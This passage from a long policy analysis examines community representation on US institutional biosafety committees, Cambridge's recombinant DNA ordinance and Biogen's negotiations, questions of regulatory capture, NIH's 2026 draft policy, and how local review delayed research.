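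Outsiders have the most weight on the smallest committee NIH allows, where they hold two of the five votes and need only one more for a majority. But Jack Keene, who chaired Duke University's committee, told a 2001 conference that the work can demand more expertise than five people have. The required number of outsiders stays at two as an institution adds specialists, so their share falls from 40 per cent on a committee of five to 17 per cent on a committee of twelve. NIH's *IBCs in a Changing Research Landscape* reports that participants at the conference wanted institutions to treat two as "a floor, not a ceiling". VICAL, a company that ran gene transfer trials, reported that outsiders outnumbered employees on its committee.

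NIH doesn't set a quorum (the minimum number of members who must be present), and many committees use a simple majority. On a committee of twelve, seven insiders could meet without either outsider, and four of them could approve a project.

The Wadsworth Center, New York State's public health laboratory, gives its community members a stronger position. Wadsworth Center's *Institutional Biosafety Committee* describes a committee with ten voting members: seven scientists, the biosafety officer and two people from the community. The committee cannot vote unless at least one of the two community members is present, and approval requires the consensus of everyone present, so a single community member can block it.

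Neither community member has a veto. If further discussion fails to produce consensus, the Center's Deputy Director, who also appoints the committee's chair, makes the final decision. A determined community member can therefore delay an application, have the committee's discussions summarized for the Deputy Director, and make one identifiable official responsible for the decision. That is much more influence than two votes in twelve would give them, but it still counts only as placation on Arnstein's ladder.

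### What Cambridge asks of its representatives

Community members can influence a committee through questions as well as votes, and a good question may change an experiment long before the committee votes on it. Cambridge offers residents free training for this. The Cambridge Public Health Department's *Guidance for Community Representatives*, last reviewed in June 2023, tells them, "Don't get lost in the science." Most representatives lack the training to challenge scientists on technical grounds, and the guidance says they shouldn't feel the need to.

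Community members should look for signs of a strong "biosafety culture", such as careful planning, attention to detail and a willingness to discuss past accidents and possible future ones. The most useful sign may be whether other committee members push back or ask detailed questions, because a layperson can notice this without understanding the answers. If the only person asking difficult questions is a layperson, the experts are probably not reviewing the research closely.

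The guidance also suggests questions to ask. These are some of the most telling, slightly reworded:

| Question | What the answer can reveal |
|---|---|
| Can you walk me through the procedure? | Whether the scientist has thought about every step, including the ones where something might spill |
| What have you learned about this work since the committee last approved it? | Whether staff change their methods after problems |
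| How do you track, screen or verify material that comes from outside? | Whether staff might be handling something more dangerous than they think |
| Do you log spills and near-spills? | Whether minor accidents reach anyone who could prevent a major one |
| How long can you maintain the biological materials if the power fails? | Whether the emergency plan has been worked out in practical detail |
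| Is there a lot of turnover among the bench scientists, and why? | Whether inexperienced people are doing the risky steps |

Past accidents suggest that these are the right questions. *Written Testimony of Edward Hammond* (2007), given to Congress, lists accidents taken mostly from biosafety committees' own minutes. In 2005 the University of California at Berkeley received dozens of samples that its staff believed contained a fairly harmless organism. The samples actually contained the bacteria that cause Rocky Mountain spotted fever, and staff handled them without adequate precautions until someone discovered the mistake. The question about verifying outside material is meant to catch this kind of error.

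At the University of Illinois at Chicago, workers propped open the doors of a BSL-3 laboratory, and the alarm failed to sound. At the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, an exhaust fan failed and a blower pushed air carrying tuberculosis bacteria into the room. Someone had turned off the alarm. The US Army had inspected and approved that laboratory a month earlier, but the inspection did not prevent the failure. Community members can ask who checks the alarms without having a degree in microbiology.

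Another of Hammond's cases shows where this approach fails. In 2005 and 2006, researchers at the University of Wisconsin at Madison worked with DNA copies of the entire Ebola genome in a BSL-3 laboratory. By his account, the NIH Guidelines required BSL-4 because the copies had not been made permanently incapable of producing live virus. The university's IBC had approved the work, and NIH had funded it without noticing the problem. A community representative who asked why the laboratory was using BSL-3 would presumably have heard a fluent answer from people who took safety seriously.

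Community members can judge the process instead of the risk when the hazard is familiar and someone competent has already set the right level of containment. They then mostly need to assess whether the work is done with care, which an attentive outsider can do. Judging the process is a poor substitute when the hazard itself is in dispute, as it was with the chimeric coronavirus in Boston. The Cambridge board of 1976 also asked what evidence supported the experts' estimates, but it had 75 hours of testimony. The guidance may be right to expect less from someone who comes to an occasional committee meeting.

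### Committees that did not meet

Community members can't question research proposals if their committee never meets. In 2004 Edward Hammond, who ran a bioweapons watchdog group called the Sunshine Project, asked 390 IBCs for their minutes, which NIH requires institutions to give to anyone who requests them. He told Undark that he was looking for weapons research, not trying to test the committees. Many institutions would not share their minutes, and some had none.

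Utah State University said its committee had approved at least 48 projects before the committee was organised. Its first meeting was an emergency session after Hammond's request. Mount Sinai Medical Center in New York said its minutes were available only on a "need to know basis", but eventually revealed that its committee did not meet. The University of Georgia's committee was responsible for reviewing a federal laboratory's experiments with the genes of the 1918 influenza virus, but it had no minutes of a review because it had not done one.

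Hammond evaluated 218 college and university committees by how they responded. GMWatch's *Breaches in biosafety approvals at major research universities* (2005), which reproduces a press report on his work, also reports the reply from the committees and NIH that many universities had simply misunderstood broadly written guidelines. NIH sent two memoranda to clarify what it expected. Misunderstanding might explain why a university withheld its minutes, but hardly why its committee had never met. But Hammond was campaigning against the expansion of these laboratories, and he chose which cases to describe to Congress. Those cases show that committees could exist only on paper, but not how many did.

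His 2006 survey is more systematic. He asked every registered committee for three years of minutes, and from the replies he selected 100 institutions with laboratories at BSL-3 or above. He then searched public databases for federal grants that seemed to need such a laboratory and checked whether the minutes recorded a review of each project.

| What the minutes showed | Institutions |
|---|---|
| A review of every such grant | 2 |
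| A review of most of them | 11 |
| A review of fewer than half | 28 |
| No review of any of them | 27 |
| No such grants to look for | 32 |

Hammond concluded that he could not fully match grants to reviews at 98 per cent of the institutions. That figure overstates the failure, because 32 of them had no grants to match. The record was still poor at the other 68, where the minutes showed reviews of every grant at only two institutions and of none at 27. Some reviews may be missing because a third of the 100 committees considered only rDNA work, and the Guidelines did not require them to review natural pathogens. Sparse minutes may also have omitted reviews that took place.

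The Sunshine Project also judged how well 439 committees complied with requests for information. Fewer than 5 per cent allowed what the group considered adequate public oversight, according to The UCSD Guardian's *Too much secrecy in biosafety oversight, report finds*. The standard was the campaign group's own, and it measures openness rather than safety. But secrecy makes a community member's job harder, because neighbours who cannot read the minutes cannot tell whether the member is representing them.

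Local law seems to have helped, though the evidence comes from only two companies. Of the twenty largest American biotechnology companies in Hammond's survey, five had registered a committee with NIH, and only two of those released their minutes. Both were based in Cambridge, whose ordinance covers private firms.

By 2021 institutions showed signs of improvement, but little enthusiasm for outside scrutiny. Undark asked eight institutions in and around New York City for minutes and permission to attend a meeting. Six weeks later, none had sent minutes. Four, including Rockefeller University, which had resisted Hammond in 2004, eventually sent them and invited the reporter to a meeting. The three meetings the reporter watched were brisk and dealt with real safety questions. These committees were the most willing to have a visitor, so they may have been better than average.

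### What community members contribute

The most complete figures on community members are nearly forty years old. They come from a questionnaire that GAO sent in May 1987 to the chairs of all 312 committees then registered with NIH, 261 of whom replied.

| Statement about the committee's community members | Public-sector chairs who called it true | Private-sector chairs who called it true |
|---|---|---|
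| They mention the community's concerns | 72% | 82% |
| They suggest worthwhile improvements to review procedures | 67% | 81% |
| They promote impartial review of colleagues' proposals | 65% | 82% |
| They sometimes raise scientific issues that insiders would have missed | 42% | 63% |
| They have contributed very little | 44% | 32% |

In GAO's confidential survey, about three quarters of the chairs said they would have kept the community seats even if NIH had stopped requiring them. This counts in the members' favour, since the chairs did not have to be polite. But a chair may also be glad to keep someone who never causes trouble, and GAO surveyed only the chairs, not the community members.

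The survey is also a weak test of lay review. GAO found that the outside members came mostly from genetic engineering, the background chairs considered least important for an outsider. Chairs most wanted people from public health, but only about a quarter of committees had one in a community seat. Much of the praise in the table may therefore be for outside scientists rather than laypeople.

Terry Kwan, who held community seats on the committees of Harvard and the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, argued at the 2001 NIH conference that institutions should give such seats to laypeople. In her experience, laypeople challenge assumptions in a way that trained scientists typically do not, and they force the committee to use plain language. Others at the conference thought a local resident would be more likely to ask whether anyone had told the fire department how to handle an emergency. But Kwan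 wanted laypeople who understood the aims and methods of science and knew a little about probability, and she recommended science teachers and charity board members.

Kwan was defending her own role, as Krimsky had done with the Cambridge board. But even if her account is set aside, an outsider such as a schoolteacher can challenge a careless professor without risking a promotion. Adelman, by contrast, did not yet have tenure when he became chair at Virginia Tech, and he needed the approval of more senior colleagues to get it. He sometimes had to tell senior researchers that their work wasn't safe enough, and the conversations could become confrontational.

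The most impressive contribution Undark witnessed came from a community member at Columbia University who had expertise in clinical research. A laboratory wanted to study both the SARS and MERS coronaviruses, and this member doubted that its procedures would keep the two from mixing. Committees understandably want outsiders who can raise such concerns, but each time they appoint one, another specialist takes a seat that a layperson might have had. Adelman doubted that any committee had achieved the public participation NIH had in mind.

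The closest other evidence comes from boards that review research on human subjects, because they also place a few outsiders among specialists. Tumilty, Young and colleagues (2025) collected 38 studies from around the world in *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership*. Nineteen used surveys, thirteen used interviews, five were case studies and one was a writing exercise, so they mostly record what people said about meetings rather than what an observer saw there.

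In these studies, most outside members without scientific training concentrated on the consent form, which explains the research to volunteers, and relied heavily on the scientists for everything else. Several studies found that scientists and doctors dominated the discussion. One compared non-scientists on review boards with members of community advisory boards, which speak for a particular population. The non-scientists felt they lacked expertise, while the advisory board members saw themselves as experts on their own communities.

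The deference probably carries over to biosafety committees, where the applications are at least as technical and the outsiders are as heavily outnumbered. The work on consent forms mostly doesn't carry over, because people who live near a laboratory sign nothing. A consent form is the one document that a layperson is especially well qualified to judge, since if she can't follow it, many volunteers won't either, and a lay member of an IBC has no equivalent to review. Cambridge's list of questions might fill that gap by giving her a part of the review that doesn't depend on the scientists' opinion. The comparison with advisory boards also suggests that a committee would do better to recruit someone for her knowledge of the neighbourhood than for her lack of scientific training.

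### Public minutes and the draft policy of 2026

Residents who have no seat on a committee can now see more of what the committees do, and can much more easily spot one that never meets. Institutions must post the minutes of every IBC meeting held since 1 June 2025 on their own websites, according to a draft template for minutes from NIH (2026). Before that, institutions had to supply minutes only on request, and campaigners such as U.S. Right to Know used freedom of information requests to get them (*Institutional Biosafety Committee (IBC) meeting minutes*).

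In August 2026 NIH proposed to replace its Guidelines. The draft, published in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), keeps the five-member minimum and the two community seats, and requires the community members to be voting members. It also extends the committee's work beyond genetic modification to toxins, prions and natural organisms that cause human disease. The rules would apply to all such research at any institution that receives NIH money, including projects that NIH did not fund. Companies without NIH money would still be exempt unless they chose to comply.

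The draft policy would also let one member or a small group approve lower-risk work, such as experiments with unmodified organisms in the second-lowest of four risk groups. At present the whole committee must review every project that needs its approval. Under the draft, the other members would be told of each approval when it was granted and receive a full report at the next meeting. The provision does not require the small group to include a community member, so community members could lose their vote on these projects.

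A good reason to delegate routine work is that it leaves the committee more time for dangerous experiments. Delegation would also legalise something that already happens. Undark cites surveys from 2002, 2007 and 2010 in which many committees admitted to expedited reviews without the full membership, against NIH's rules. Residents would lose little if the delegated projects really are low-risk, but specialists would usually decide whether they are.

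Two other changes would strengthen the public's position. First, committees would have to use a standard form for their minutes, recording the risks they identified, the containment level they set, and the number of votes for, against and abstaining. A reader could see that a project passed by ten votes to two, but not necessarily who the two were or what they said, because NIH does not ask committees to attribute remarks to individuals. Second, a recommendation accompanying the form says that a quorum should include at least one non-affiliated member. Because this is not a requirement, seven insiders on a committee of twelve could still meet without one.

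The draft would also require institutions to post every accident report on their websites, after removing sensitive details, even for minor incidents that they need not send to NIH. People can currently get such reports through the Freedom of Information Act, according to NIH's comparison of the old and new rules (2026), but they have to know to ask. Posting the reports would go some way towards meeting the test of information for all residents, not just the two on the committee. It would still depend on laboratory staff reporting their own accidents.

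NIH's main sanction would remain the loss of funding, and it has not actively looked for violations. Jessica Tucker, a senior NIH official, told Undark that the agency did not audit IBCs because that "isn't really our role as a funder". Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist who has sat on Rutgers University's committee for 20 years and thinks it works well, wants binding law and an independent federal agency to enforce it. He criticizes the present system for leaving the review of research to the institution that will carry it out, and adding a third or fourth community member would not change that.

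A separate US policy from July 2026 requires an expert review entity for high-risk life sciences research. Expert review may catch technical mistakes that community members would struggle to notice, like the one Hammond described in Wisconsin. It does not replace community members' seats, which are justified by premise 1 rather than by expertise.

NIH accepted comments on its draft biosafety policy until 19 October 2026. The policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes the final version, which could not happen before April 2027. Until then, the existing Guidelines apply. They reserve two seats on each committee for community members but don't require either member to be present when the committee votes.

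## Capture and the lapse of oversight in Cambridge

A research institution picks the members of its own biosafety committee, but Cambridge's city manager picked most of the members of the Cambridge Biohazards Committee (CBC). The CBC was therefore better placed to meet premise 5, that a local body can stay independent over time. Yet by 1979 it had lost so many members that it could barely function, and the ordinance it existed to enforce had lapsed in 1978 without anyone noticing. Biogen, which wanted to open its laboratory in East Cambridge, pointed out the lapse in 1980 and then helped shape the new rules.

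The lapse in oversight was probably ordinary neglect, and the rules that Biogen helped to shape were in most respects stronger than the old ones, although the episode resembles an industry taking over its overseer.

### What a charge of capture needs

Capture occurs when an overseer's decisions steadily shift toward the interests of those it oversees and away from the public's. The economist George Stigler made the idea influential in 1971, when he argued that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit. He wanted researchers to infer a rule's purpose from who gained from it, writing that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects".

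Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that nearly every rule benefits somebody, so anyone who looks for a winner will find one. They are also wary of evidence about motives. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek repeal of the law that regulated railways, because the commission enforcing it would favor the railways more as it got older. Scholars have often quoted the letter as evidence of capture, but it shows only what one man with a stake in the outcome expected.

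Before they accept a charge of capture, Carpenter and Moss want three things:

- an account of the public interest that critics could show to be wrong
- a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's
- deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused a good part of the shift

They admit that this standard may miss some real cases of capture. A more suspicious observer might presume capture whenever an overseer keeps adopting what the industry proposes. That test is easier to apply, but anyone using it would judge a board captured even if the proposals it accepted were right.

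Persuasion, compromise and neglect can all look like capture from outside. A board persuaded by good evidence would have reached the same view whoever supplied it. By 1980 biologists had good reason to think the first NIH rules too strict, so a Cambridge committee could have relaxed its own rules without favouring anyone. In a legitimate compromise, a board gives up something the public values less for something the public values more, and can say openly what it traded. In cases of neglect, members gradually leave, nobody replaces them and inspections stop. Laboratories may benefit, but they did not cause the neglect.

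Carpenter and Moss call capture weak if the public is still better off with the rules than without them, and strong if the public would be better off scrapping the rules or starting again.

An industry can capture a local board through money, information or the choice of members. The money includes campaign contributions, the hope of a later job, and the taxes and wages that a firm can threaten to take to another city. A board may also have only the laboratory to tell it what a precaution would cost or what might go wrong, and its members can come to see every problem as the laboratory does, even if nobody has offered them anything. Whoever appoints the members can settle many decisions in advance by choosing people sympathetic to the industry. Disclosure rules can expose a financial interest, and an independent inspector can supply missing facts, but neither does much about a biased appointment.

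### How the oversight lapsed

Cambridge's 1977 ordinance gave the CBC a great deal of work but few provisions to sustain it. It set no terms of office, meeting dates or budget and had no rule on conflicts of interest. It authorised the city manager to provide staff but did not require him to.

Scheffler writes that in spring 1979 the committee's chair reported that the loss of members would leave "no duly constituted committee" to enforce the rules. Harvard and MIT were still subject to the NIH Guidelines, so the committee may have seemed to have little left to do.

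By then it had no valid ordinance to enforce either. In 1978 the city had passed an ordinance creating the post of health commissioner, and parts of it cancelled the gene-splicing rules. City officials did not notice at the time, according to McKibben (1980), in *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*. MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* gives a slightly different explanation, that the city mistakenly left the rules out of its annually published bylaws. The Harvard student newspaper also missed the lapse, and in late October 1980 it was still describing the gene-splicing ordinance as current law.

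Alfred Vellucci, now a councillor, did not believe it was an accident and told the council that "someone connected with the universities" had tampered with the ordinance. The universities had a motive, since some of their biologists resented the local rules. But Carpenter and Moss compare inferring guilt from motive alone to convicting a son of his father's murder because the two had argued a few days earlier. McKibben does not report that Vellucci offered any evidence.

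Neglect is the better explanation, partly because the same thing happened in Boston. Lipson (2003) writes in *The Cambridge Model* that Boston had an almost identical ordinance but had let its standing committee lapse. Boston University could therefore restrict access to the details of its proposed high-containment laboratory and largely set the terms of the debate. Lipson was Cambridge's director of environmental health and had some reason to make his own city look good. Still, both cities lost their committees under nearly the same ordinance, which suggests a weakness in its design.

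The lapse mattered most for private companies, because the ordinance had been the only rule binding them. In The Harvard Crimson's *Hospitality, Cambridge Style* (1980), Vellucci complained that without a local rule, firms "can just tell us to go to hell". Neglect had led to much the same result as a captured committee might have.

### What Biogen wanted

Scientists from several countries, including some from Harvard and MIT, started Biogen in 1978, with headquarters in Switzerland. When the company began looking for an American site in January 1980, one of its investors warned that Cambridge's biohazards committee would limit its work there and suggested neighbouring cities instead.

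The company's American advisers insisted on being close to Harvard or MIT. Its vice-president for finance could find no suitable site in neighboring Somerville, and officials in nearby Malden had raised concerns. He concluded that Cambridge was better, despite its stricter rules, because it had already been through its dispute over gene splicing and the surrounding towns had not.

In its letter to the CBC, however, Biogen told the city that Cambridge was "only a preference". McKibben's *The Gene-Splicers Return* (1980) quoted the Biogen executive Andre Muller as saying the firm had "several viable options", and noted that the city would lose about 100 potential jobs, half of them blue-collar, if Biogen left. According to the internal papers that Scheffler found, the only plausible fallback was ten minutes' drive away. The threat to leave was therefore weaker than it sounded, but the councillors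 had no way of knowing this and had to bargain using information from the company.

Biogen did want rules, though. Its lawyer, Kenneth Novack, told McKibben there was "a degree of predictability in dealing with Cambridge". A later ban would hurt a firm about to spend millions on a building more than an inspection would, so restoring the lapsed ordinance was in Biogen's interest.

Some neighbours were less keen. At a three-hour hearing in October, Mary Nicoloro, who had served on the citizens' review board of 1976, said that every mother in East Cambridge was "very frightened". She asked how anyone could in good conscience allow houses next to the plant. McKibben (1980) reported in *City Hears Debate on Biogen Plans* that Sheldon Krimsky, another former member, wanted the city to license such firms. Walter Gilbert, who had just won a Nobel Prize and was on Biogen's board, assured the committee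 that the work would be safe.

In November the council re-enacted the ordinance and recalled the review board to consider manufacturing. James Sullivan, the city manager, had asked the board about public health in 1976, but now he said its purpose would "not be to obstruct companies, or to have them not consider Cambridge". Scheffler reports a nearly identical charge, "not to obstruct such activity", but says it was given to the revived CBC. Whichever body it was, Sullivan had told it in advance to find terms for the work rather than decide whether to allow it.

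### The negotiations and the 1981 ordinance

The board and the CBC examined the proposal together. Biogen's plans raised questions that university laboratories had not. Academic researchers generally grew bacteria in volumes of less than ten litres, but Biogen was planning a 1,000-litre fermenter, according to *U.S. Biogen Operations Set for Fall* (Rosenberg, 1981). The liquid would have to be disposed of, and Krimsky suggested making firms pay for state-certified consultants to check the wastewater for live organisms.

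In December the board questioned Biogen's president about the neighbourhood's leaky wooden sewers. Biogen agreed to sterilise its waste on site before releasing it, which was much cheaper than having it hauled away. The agreement was the clearest benefit residents got from the talks, and it protected them whichever pipes the city connected to the building.

Biogen also accepted inspections, health monitoring of its workers and fees to pay for the oversight. It refused annual permit reviews and wanted one lasting approval instead, because the city might otherwise withdraw the permit for a costly building in any year.

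In April 1981, after three hours of debate, the council passed the new ordinance by eight votes to one, with Vellucci opposed. It allowed large-scale work under the NIH Guidelines, with annual inspections and health and safety checks for employees. The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA* highlighted an amendment that made every firm doing gene splicing share the cost of professional enforcement staff. "Why should we pay for the profits of private industry?" asked Councillor Saundra Graham. Harvard, which had endorsed the ordinance before the council added the amendment, also had to pay a share.

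Biogen's president said the ordinance held "no surprises". It had replaced the yearly public permit review with an annual inspection, as his company wanted.

### Capture or a bargain

Several facts support a charge of capture. Biogen worked with both city bodies on the specifications for its laboratory and had begun renovating the building before the council voted. Sullivan had ruled out obstruction at the start. While the review board was setting conditions for the project, one of its members also sat on the Cambridge Industrial Development Finance Agency, which helped to arrange a $4.5 million construction loan for Biogen.

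However, it was that member who asked whether the city had zoned the site for gene splicing, a question the rest of the board had overlooked and one that could have delayed the project. The member may well have known to ask because of the other job. This doesn't remove the conflict of interest, but it shows that a person with a conflict can still be useful to a board.

The argument that the 1981 ordinance was a legitimate bargain rests mainly on its contents. On a reasonable account of the public interest, residents needed at least as much protection from an escape as the 1977 ordinance had promised, and someone able to enforce it. The 1981 ordinance kept the NIH Guidelines and added permits for large-scale work and a paid enforcement staff. Krimsky, a critic of the company, had asked for licensing six months earlier. If the industry had controlled the outcome, it probably would not have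 given its critics so much of what they wanted.

Biogen clearly meant to get its way on the annual review, and it did. Residents lost the chance to reconsider the permit in public each year. Inspections do not replace that chance, because an inspector checks only whether the laboratory is following the rules. But Biogen had a respectable reason for its demand and gave a good deal in return. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this is weak capture at most, confined to one provision, and it could just as fairly be called a concession.

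Someone using Stigler's method would find more capture than this, because Biogen plainly gained from settled rules. In one version of his theory, established firms like regulation because it keeps out competitors. The Cambridge rules did not do that, since the Genetics Institute, another gene-splicing company, settled in the city the next year.

A better objection is that the whole city would share the tax revenue, while East Cambridge would bear the risk of living beside the fermenter. Sullivan could think the deal was good for the city and Nicoloro could think it was bad for her street without either being wrong. The waste treatment partly addressed her worry about the hazard, but not her view that such plants belonged somewhere isolated.

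### Vellucci changes his mind

When the 1981 ordinance passed, Vellucci said he had always thought that DNA work "should not be done in a city of 100,000 people". A few months earlier, he had gone to Somerville to urge its aldermen to adopt tough rules, as The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Firm Withdraws Bid Amid Regulation* reported. The Genetics Institute had wanted to build there, close to the Cambridge border, but withdrew its bid.

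In 1982 the same company sought approval for a site in West Cambridge. Its chief executive later recalled that Vellucci told him in a private meeting, "I'm going to roast you", but said not to worry, because "I want you here". The executive said Vellucci was interested in the jobs and taxes but would attack the company at the public hearing for political purposes.

This is one businessman's recollection, but Vellucci's public behaviour soon supported it. He attended the ribbon-cutting for a Biogen plant and said he had "no fear of recombinant DNA as long as it paid taxes", according to *From Controversy to Cure*.

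Vellucci had good reasons to care about taxes. Cambridge had been losing factories for decades. In the 1960s the city had cleared homes and businesses in East Cambridge for a NASA headquarters that was never built, and in 1980 Massachusetts voters had limited the property taxes that cities could collect. A councillor may decide that his constituents now need jobs more than they need protection from a risk that experts have come to think is small. But Vellucci was wrong to hide this decision from them. Residents who watched him attack the company at a hearing would have thought somebody was still pressing their case.

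The public may have been paying little attention. When Biogen applied to expand in 1982, no residents came to oppose it, and the CBC's chair called this "the biggest news". Residents may have been satisfied with the rules or won over by the promise of jobs. With no opponents there, the committee heard mostly from the applicant.

### The industry recommends regulation

Eleven companies founded the Massachusetts Biotechnology Council in 1984 to lobby the federal government, but the council soon turned to local politics. Two-thirds of the companies in a 1990 survey feared that local rules would hinder them, and they wanted rules that were "smooth" and free of "harassment". The council recommended that towns adopt rules before a company arrived, rather than start arguing about them when one applied.

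In the early 1990s the council offered towns a model ordinance based, like Cambridge's, on the NIH Guidelines. But Scheffler stresses that it gave the power to approve and monitor work to the board of health rather than to public hearings, on terms that suited companies. In 2009 the council launched its "Bio-Ready" campaign, which rated towns from bronze to platinum on their readiness for biotechnology. Zoning and sewer access counted, but the clearest way to earn platinum was to pass an ordinance modelled on Cambridge's.

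By Carpenter and Moss's standard, whether the industry captured local regulation varies from town to town across the state. In a town with no rules, the model ordinance would bind private companies to the NIH Guidelines. In a town whose residents would otherwise have held their own hearings, the same text might take away their chance to ask about their drains, as the Cambridge board had done. The council's intention was clear in both cases, but only the second town stood to lose something the public needed.

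The companies also had a financial reason to want regulation. Banks were reluctant to lend for laboratories, which are expensive and hard to convert to other uses, and public opposition could delay construction. Lenders and landlords asked the CBC for proof that a company had been through the city's approval process. A permit was worth more if outsiders trusted the committee's checks, so firms had some interest in keeping the committee competent.

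### Safeguards against neglect and capture

Most of Cambridge's failures had fairly simple remedies.

| What went wrong | Safeguard | What it would have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Members left the CBC and nobody replaced them | Fixed terms that end in different years, with a deadline for filling each seat | The city manager would have known when each vacancy was coming and had a duty to fill it |
| Nobody noticed that the ordinance had lapsed | A budget for staff and a yearly report to the council on the rules in force | Someone would have had to look up the ordinance by 1979 |
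| A review board member also sat on the agency arranging Biogen's loan | Disclosure of outside posts as well as personal investments | Residents could have judged the conflict, and the member could have given advice without voting |
| Vellucci privately reassured a company he planned to attack in public | A public record of officials' meetings with applicants | Residents could at least have asked him what he had said |

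Fixed terms are common on research committees. For example, the Alabama College of Osteopathic Medicine's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Charter* (2021) sets renewable three-year terms and staggers those of internal members so that they do not all leave together. But fixed terms do not ensure that people volunteer. Boston's committee has two-year terms, and the city still has to advertise for residents, so the deadline for filling a seat matters more than the length of the term.

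The disclosure rule would also need careful wording. NIH bars members of an institution's biosafety committee from reviewing a project in which they take part or have a direct financial interest. That rule would stop a scientist from reviewing her own experiment, but it probably wouldn't cover the Cambridge board member, whose link to Biogen's loan came through a public agency.

Biogen objected only to yearly reviews of its permit, so the council could have met that objection and still reviewed the ordinance itself every year. Under the City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (1993), a later revision of the ordinance, permits come up for renewal annually, but the city can refuse renewal only if it finds, after a hearing, that the holder has materially failed to comply. This gives the city a regular occasion to check compliance without letting it withdraw a compliant company's permit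 at renewal just because it has changed its mind.

The 1993 text addresses several of the earlier weaknesses. It charges the cost of the CBC's staff and consultants to all permit holders, so no single company can cut off the committee's funding by withholding its share. It makes the members special municipal employees, and the Cambridge Public Health Department's *2023 Cambridge Biosafety Forum* (2023) lists the state's conflict-of-interest law for municipal employees among its resources. To guard against inattention, it also provides that an NIH amendment takes effect in Cambridge if the health commissioner does not act on it within sixty days, and that the last version of the NIH Guidelines stays in force there if NIH abolishes them.

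The committee has survived, but officials do most of its work. By 2003 it was meeting monthly and required applicants to bring floor plans and explain their experiments in person, but Lipson wrote that city staff carried out most inspections because members had limited time. Lipson now chairs the committee, according to the Cambridge Public Health Department's *Laboratory Biosafety* page. Paid staff are far less likely than volunteers to let an ordinance disappear unnoticed. But the 1993 ordinance does not reserve any seats on the committee for laypeople, and it still sets no terms for the members.

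## Effects of local review on research

Many Cambridge biologists thought in 1977 that the city's ordinance would cripple their work, but by the 1990s the Massachusetts biotechnology industry was urging towns to copy it. Both views can be right, since a rule that delays one experiment may make the next laboratory easier to build. It is well documented that local review delayed some research and led some to relocate, but the evidence that it made laboratories safer, or residents more willing to accept them, is weaker.

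### Researchers who waited or left

In December 1976, five months into the moratorium, David Baltimore of MIT predicted that many top researchers would leave Cambridge unless the council lifted it. Everett Mendelsohn, a Harvard historian of science, thought Baltimore was trying to pressure the citizens' board. John Dowling, who chaired Harvard's biology department, knew of nobody who would leave. Mcginn (1976), in *Nobel Laureate Predicts Exodus Due to DNA Ban*, reported that the moratorium had so far directly affected only one Harvard researcher, Tom Maniatis.

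Maniatis was a new assistant professor and wanted to clone a piece of DNA by putting it into bacteria. "We had everything ready, and we couldn't do anything," he recalls in the Lasker Foundation's *Following a Different Track*. James Watson offered him space at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and he never moved into his Harvard laboratory. *Tom Maniatis*, a profile by his former department, Harvard MCB, describes him as "liberated" by the moratorium. He eventually returned to Harvard, and the Genetics Institute, the company he founded with Mark Ptashne in 1980, ended up in Cambridge too.

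The ordinance of 1977 ended the moratorium but kept a narrower ban. Baltimore told MIT's provost that the ban still ruled out research that was "legal by NIH", and added, "We need to be cloning now." MIT already had a P3 laboratory, but Harvard's was unfinished. Scheffler recounts that Harvard's biologists borrowed laboratory space at MIT, at Cold Spring Harbor or farther away. Some of them would have had to work elsewhere under the NIH Guidelines alone, though the dispute may have delayed construction of Harvard's laboratory.

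Melvin Chalfen, the city's health commissioner, conceded that many biologists felt "severely handicapped" beside colleagues elsewhere, but he wasn't very sympathetic. He thought that if no host organism was safe enough for an experiment, the rule gave scientists a motive to create one.

A delay of a few months could matter a great deal because several laboratories were trying to make bacteria produce insulin. The Harvard Crimson's *A Scientific Race Recombining DNA* (1978) noted that the winner could expect lucrative drug contracts and probably a Nobel Prize. Chira's *Red Tape and DNA* reports that a University of California team made a discovery in the spring of 1977 that workers in a Harvard laboratory said they could have pursued if not for the ban.

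This was probably the cloning of the rat insulin gene, which a San Francisco team announced that May. If so, the comparison is a little unfair to Cambridge, because the San Francisco team had broken the Guidelines by first cloning the gene in a carrier that NIH had not yet certified. The team then repeated the work with an approved one.

Walter Gilbert went farthest to find a laboratory, taking a group of students and postdoctoral researchers to Porton Down, the British germ warfare establishment, in the summer of 1978 to try to make human insulin in bacteria. In the DNA Learning Center's *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert*, he describes flying over with "a laboratory in a kit" and working for a month in P4 conditions, with gas masks within reach.

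It is unclear how far Cambridge's rules were responsible for the trip. Scheffler writes that Gilbert feared they would delay him, and they did prohibit P4 work. But The Harvard Crimson's *Sorry It Sort of Leaked* (1978) reported that only Britain, with its less stringent regulations, allowed the experiment. If so, national rules would have required him to go abroad wherever in the United States he worked. The caption to his interview attributes the trip to a moratorium, but the one in Cambridge had ended about eighteen months earlier.

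The experiment failed because of contamination, not regulation. Dried rat DNA on a tube or gel plate had mixed with the human material during preparation, so the scientists got the code for rat insulin, which they had already cloned. Harvard's biohazards officer then told researchers to clean their glassware in acid.

Genentech, a small Californian company, was the first to make human insulin, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Sources of Medical Technology* (1995). The university team in San Francisco, which was not subject to Cambridge's ordinance, also lost the race, so local rules are a weak explanation for Harvard's defeat.

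Harvard still lobbied Congress for a law that would override local rules. One of its officials told Chira that researchers should not have to choose a university based on its town's regulations. Maxine Singer, who had defended the NIH Guidelines before the Cambridge council, also argued for national standards because she thought widely varying local requirements would burden a promising field (National Library of Medicine). But a White House aide called Cambridge's approach a "liveable compromise" and was reluctant to override it.

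Scheffler writes that neighbouring communities held up Boston's high-containment laboratory, the NEIDL, by several years. Lawsuits and federal reviews took up most of that time, and the city's approval was the only thing missing for just the last year before it was granted. Local review alone therefore accounts for about one of the fifteen years between the federal grant and the arrival of the first BSL-4 organisms.

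### Companies in search of a town

A new company can leave town more easily than a university can. The founders of the Genetics Institute wanted to be within fifteen minutes of Harvard by public transport, and in late 1980 they chose a former silversmithing building in Somerville. Somerville had no gene-splicing ordinance because no university laboratories there did gene splicing.

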